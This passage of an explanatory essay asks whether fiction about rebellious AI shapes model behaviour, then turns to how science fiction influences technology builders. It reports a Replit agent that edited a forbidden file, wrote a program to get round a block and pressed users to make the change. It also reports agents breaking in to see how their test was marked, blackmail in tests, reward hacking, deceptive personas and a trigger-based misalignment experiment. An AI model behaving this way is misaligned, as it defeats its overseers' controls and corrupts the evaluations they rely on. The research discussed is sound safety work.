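Even if fiction does have this effect, it seems odd to hold novelists responsible. Arthur C. Clarke didn't intend his writing in 1968 to train AI models. AI companies decide what to put into their models, how to train them afterwards and when to release them. Novelists might also reasonably resent being blamed for a model's behavior if they never agreed to the use of their work. IFLScience notes that Anthropic, which now says Claude picked up bad expectations from fiction, had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had used their work without permission or payment.

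Anthropic didn't ask writers to stop writing such stories, and its researchers treat the problem as theirs to fix. The short version of the claim makes this easy to forget. Even if stories about HAL had helped cause the blackmail, the company could have trained Claude for work with tools before testing it on that work, and it has since done so.

Transformer lists other options for companies: filtering out text about AI villains, labelling it as bad so that the model learns not to imitate it, and adding stories about benevolent AIs. One organisation has received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". Labelling has an advantage over filtering, because a model trained on labelled examples may learn to recognise bad ones that nobody labelled.

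Safety researchers have also published a great deal about rebellious AI, in more practical detail than any film. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own safety experiments. It had probably learned this from transcripts of the experiment that Anthropic had made public. Transformer reports that the company had to take extra measures to remove the deception. This is one of the clearest known cases of a model imitating a bad AI it had read about.

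Some of that writing could do harm even if it gave models no villain to imitate. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety and security, wants to keep discussions of security measures out of training data, because a model that had to work out how to get round them itself would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. No robot-uprising film explains how to defeat the monitoring at a real AI company, so this is a stronger reason to filter research than to filter films like *The Terminator*.

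The AI Futures Project, which published a detailed forecast of an AI takeover called *AI 2027*, has had to answer the charge that it was contributing to the problem. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more scenario makes little difference, since models learn from almost everything anyone has written. That defence works well for a single essay but is less convincing for *The Terminator*, which has produced forty years of sequels, reviews, jokes and arguments. The group also argues, surely rightly, that if the effect turns out to be serious, companies should clean up their training data, because nobody could organise the whole world to stop talking about AI.

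### Misconduct that needs no story

A science-fiction writer who commented on the article in Transformer thinks researchers have the explanation backwards. The writer argues that fictional AIs seek power and resist shutdown because it is reasonable from their point of view, and that a real AI would have the same reasons. So a resemblance between Claude and HAL doesn't show that Claude copied HAL, since both may have had a goal that somebody was about to stop them from pursuing.

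The AI Futures Project thinks later training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which is rare among people on the internet and fictional robots. The group expects training that rewards models for finishing difficult tasks to become increasingly important. Such training could produce a model that treats every rule as an obstacle, even if the model had never read a story about AI.

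Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit that was told not to edit an important file. The agent edited it anyway, because that was the natural way to solve its problem. When the company blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get round the block, and then tried to persuade human users to make the change. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had a similar motive. They apparently broke in to find out how their test was being marked, and it is hard to think of a film in which robots do that.

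The AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Hu that tests the hypothesis more directly. It used two sets of fake documents, one describing Claude as constantly reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task, and the other describing it as never doing so. Models trained on the first set were more likely to cheat, but training that addressed their behaviour removed most of the difference. The results in *Alignment Pretraining* partly counter this, because the effect of reading about good AIs did survive further training. Neither experiment settles what happens to a much larger model after it has been rewarded for success over a long period of training.

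Reward and character may also combine to cause misbehaviour. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Claude cheated, and then began to misbehave in other destructive ways, as though it had concluded that it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the training. Once they had asked for cheating, it no longer seemed to imply a bad character. The cheating could start without any story, but Claude must have learned somewhere that people who cheat also do other bad things, and it could have learned that from novels, newspapers or nearly anything else people have written.

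That makes good stories look like a promising safeguard, but they may not be enough. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on text about good AIs did not protect it from this kind of spread, in which learning one narrow bad behaviour leads to many others. Qureshi, summarising a podcast with the researcher Owain Evans, reports that good examples can also hide a problem. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model usually behaved well but became misaligned whenever somebody mentioned the sea.

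Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Anthropic had used the methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, yet Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in the British test, where nobody was threatening to shut it down. Fiction seems to explain that attack less well than it explains the blackmail, which happened in a test that closely resembled a film.

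### Builders who take fiction as a brief

Stories can also affect machines through the people who design them. For the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, researchers interviewed 20 people working on AI in Britain about what they read for pleasure. Literature played a part in their choice of career and research topic, and in how they thought about ethics. Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a novel could affect what somebody builds.

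The British science-fiction novelist Charles Stross thinks this influence has been bad. In a 2023 essay for *Scientific American*, he argues that rich men in technology are trying to build what they read about when they were young, and have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. He quotes a joke by the writer and game designer Alex Blechman, in which a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. His best example is Mark Zuckerberg, who spent $10 billion on a virtual world called the Metaverse, an idea from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

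Stross says that novelists like him are entertainers who recycle one another's ideas, and that any foresight is accidental. He compares science fiction to a language model trained on the output of earlier language models. This is a good reason not to base a business plan on a novel. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold makes a similar point in Nautilus, saying that fiction rewards drama, while product development needs prudence, lawyers and the public.

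The economics blogger Noah Smith rightly points out in *In defense of science fiction* (Noahpinion) that Stross makes two nearly opposite complaints. The joke is about people who misread a well-meant warning, but much of Stross's essay is about the elitism and racism of early science-fiction editors, whose message the billionaires supposedly understood correctly. Only the complaint about misreading applies to robot-uprising films, and it needs some adjustment. Companies want the tireless household robot from the first half-hour of *I, Robot*, and nobody is trying to build the uprising. The film has to make that robot attractive to explain why its characters buy one.

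Alex Proyas, who directed *I, Robot*, thinks Tesla has copied the look of his film. In October 2024, at an event called "We, Robot", Elon Musk's company showed off a humanoid robot called Optimus, a driverless taxi called the Cybercab and an automated bus called the Robovan. Proyas posted pictures of the three machines next to images from his film and wrote, "Hey Elon, Can I have my designs back please?" According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘My Robots’* (2024), replies were mixed, and one person told him to be happy that somebody might actually put the designs into production.

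Silicon UK's *I, Robot Filmmaker Says Tesla Copied His Designs* found Optimus only vaguely similar to the film's robots. The taxi was closer to the film's self-driving Audi, and the bus to the vehicle that carries the robots. Fortune (2024) reported that Proyas hadn't sued. The resemblance and the name of the event suggest somebody at Tesla liked the film or Asimov's book, but they don't prove anyone copied the designs.

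If Tesla did borrow from the film, it borrowed the look of the robots and vans, which was the least dangerous part. VIKI's power came from its connection to the robots. A company could copy the van's design without copying that connection. Another company, whose engineers had never seen *I, Robot*, might connect all its robots to one computer because that was the cheapest way to update them.
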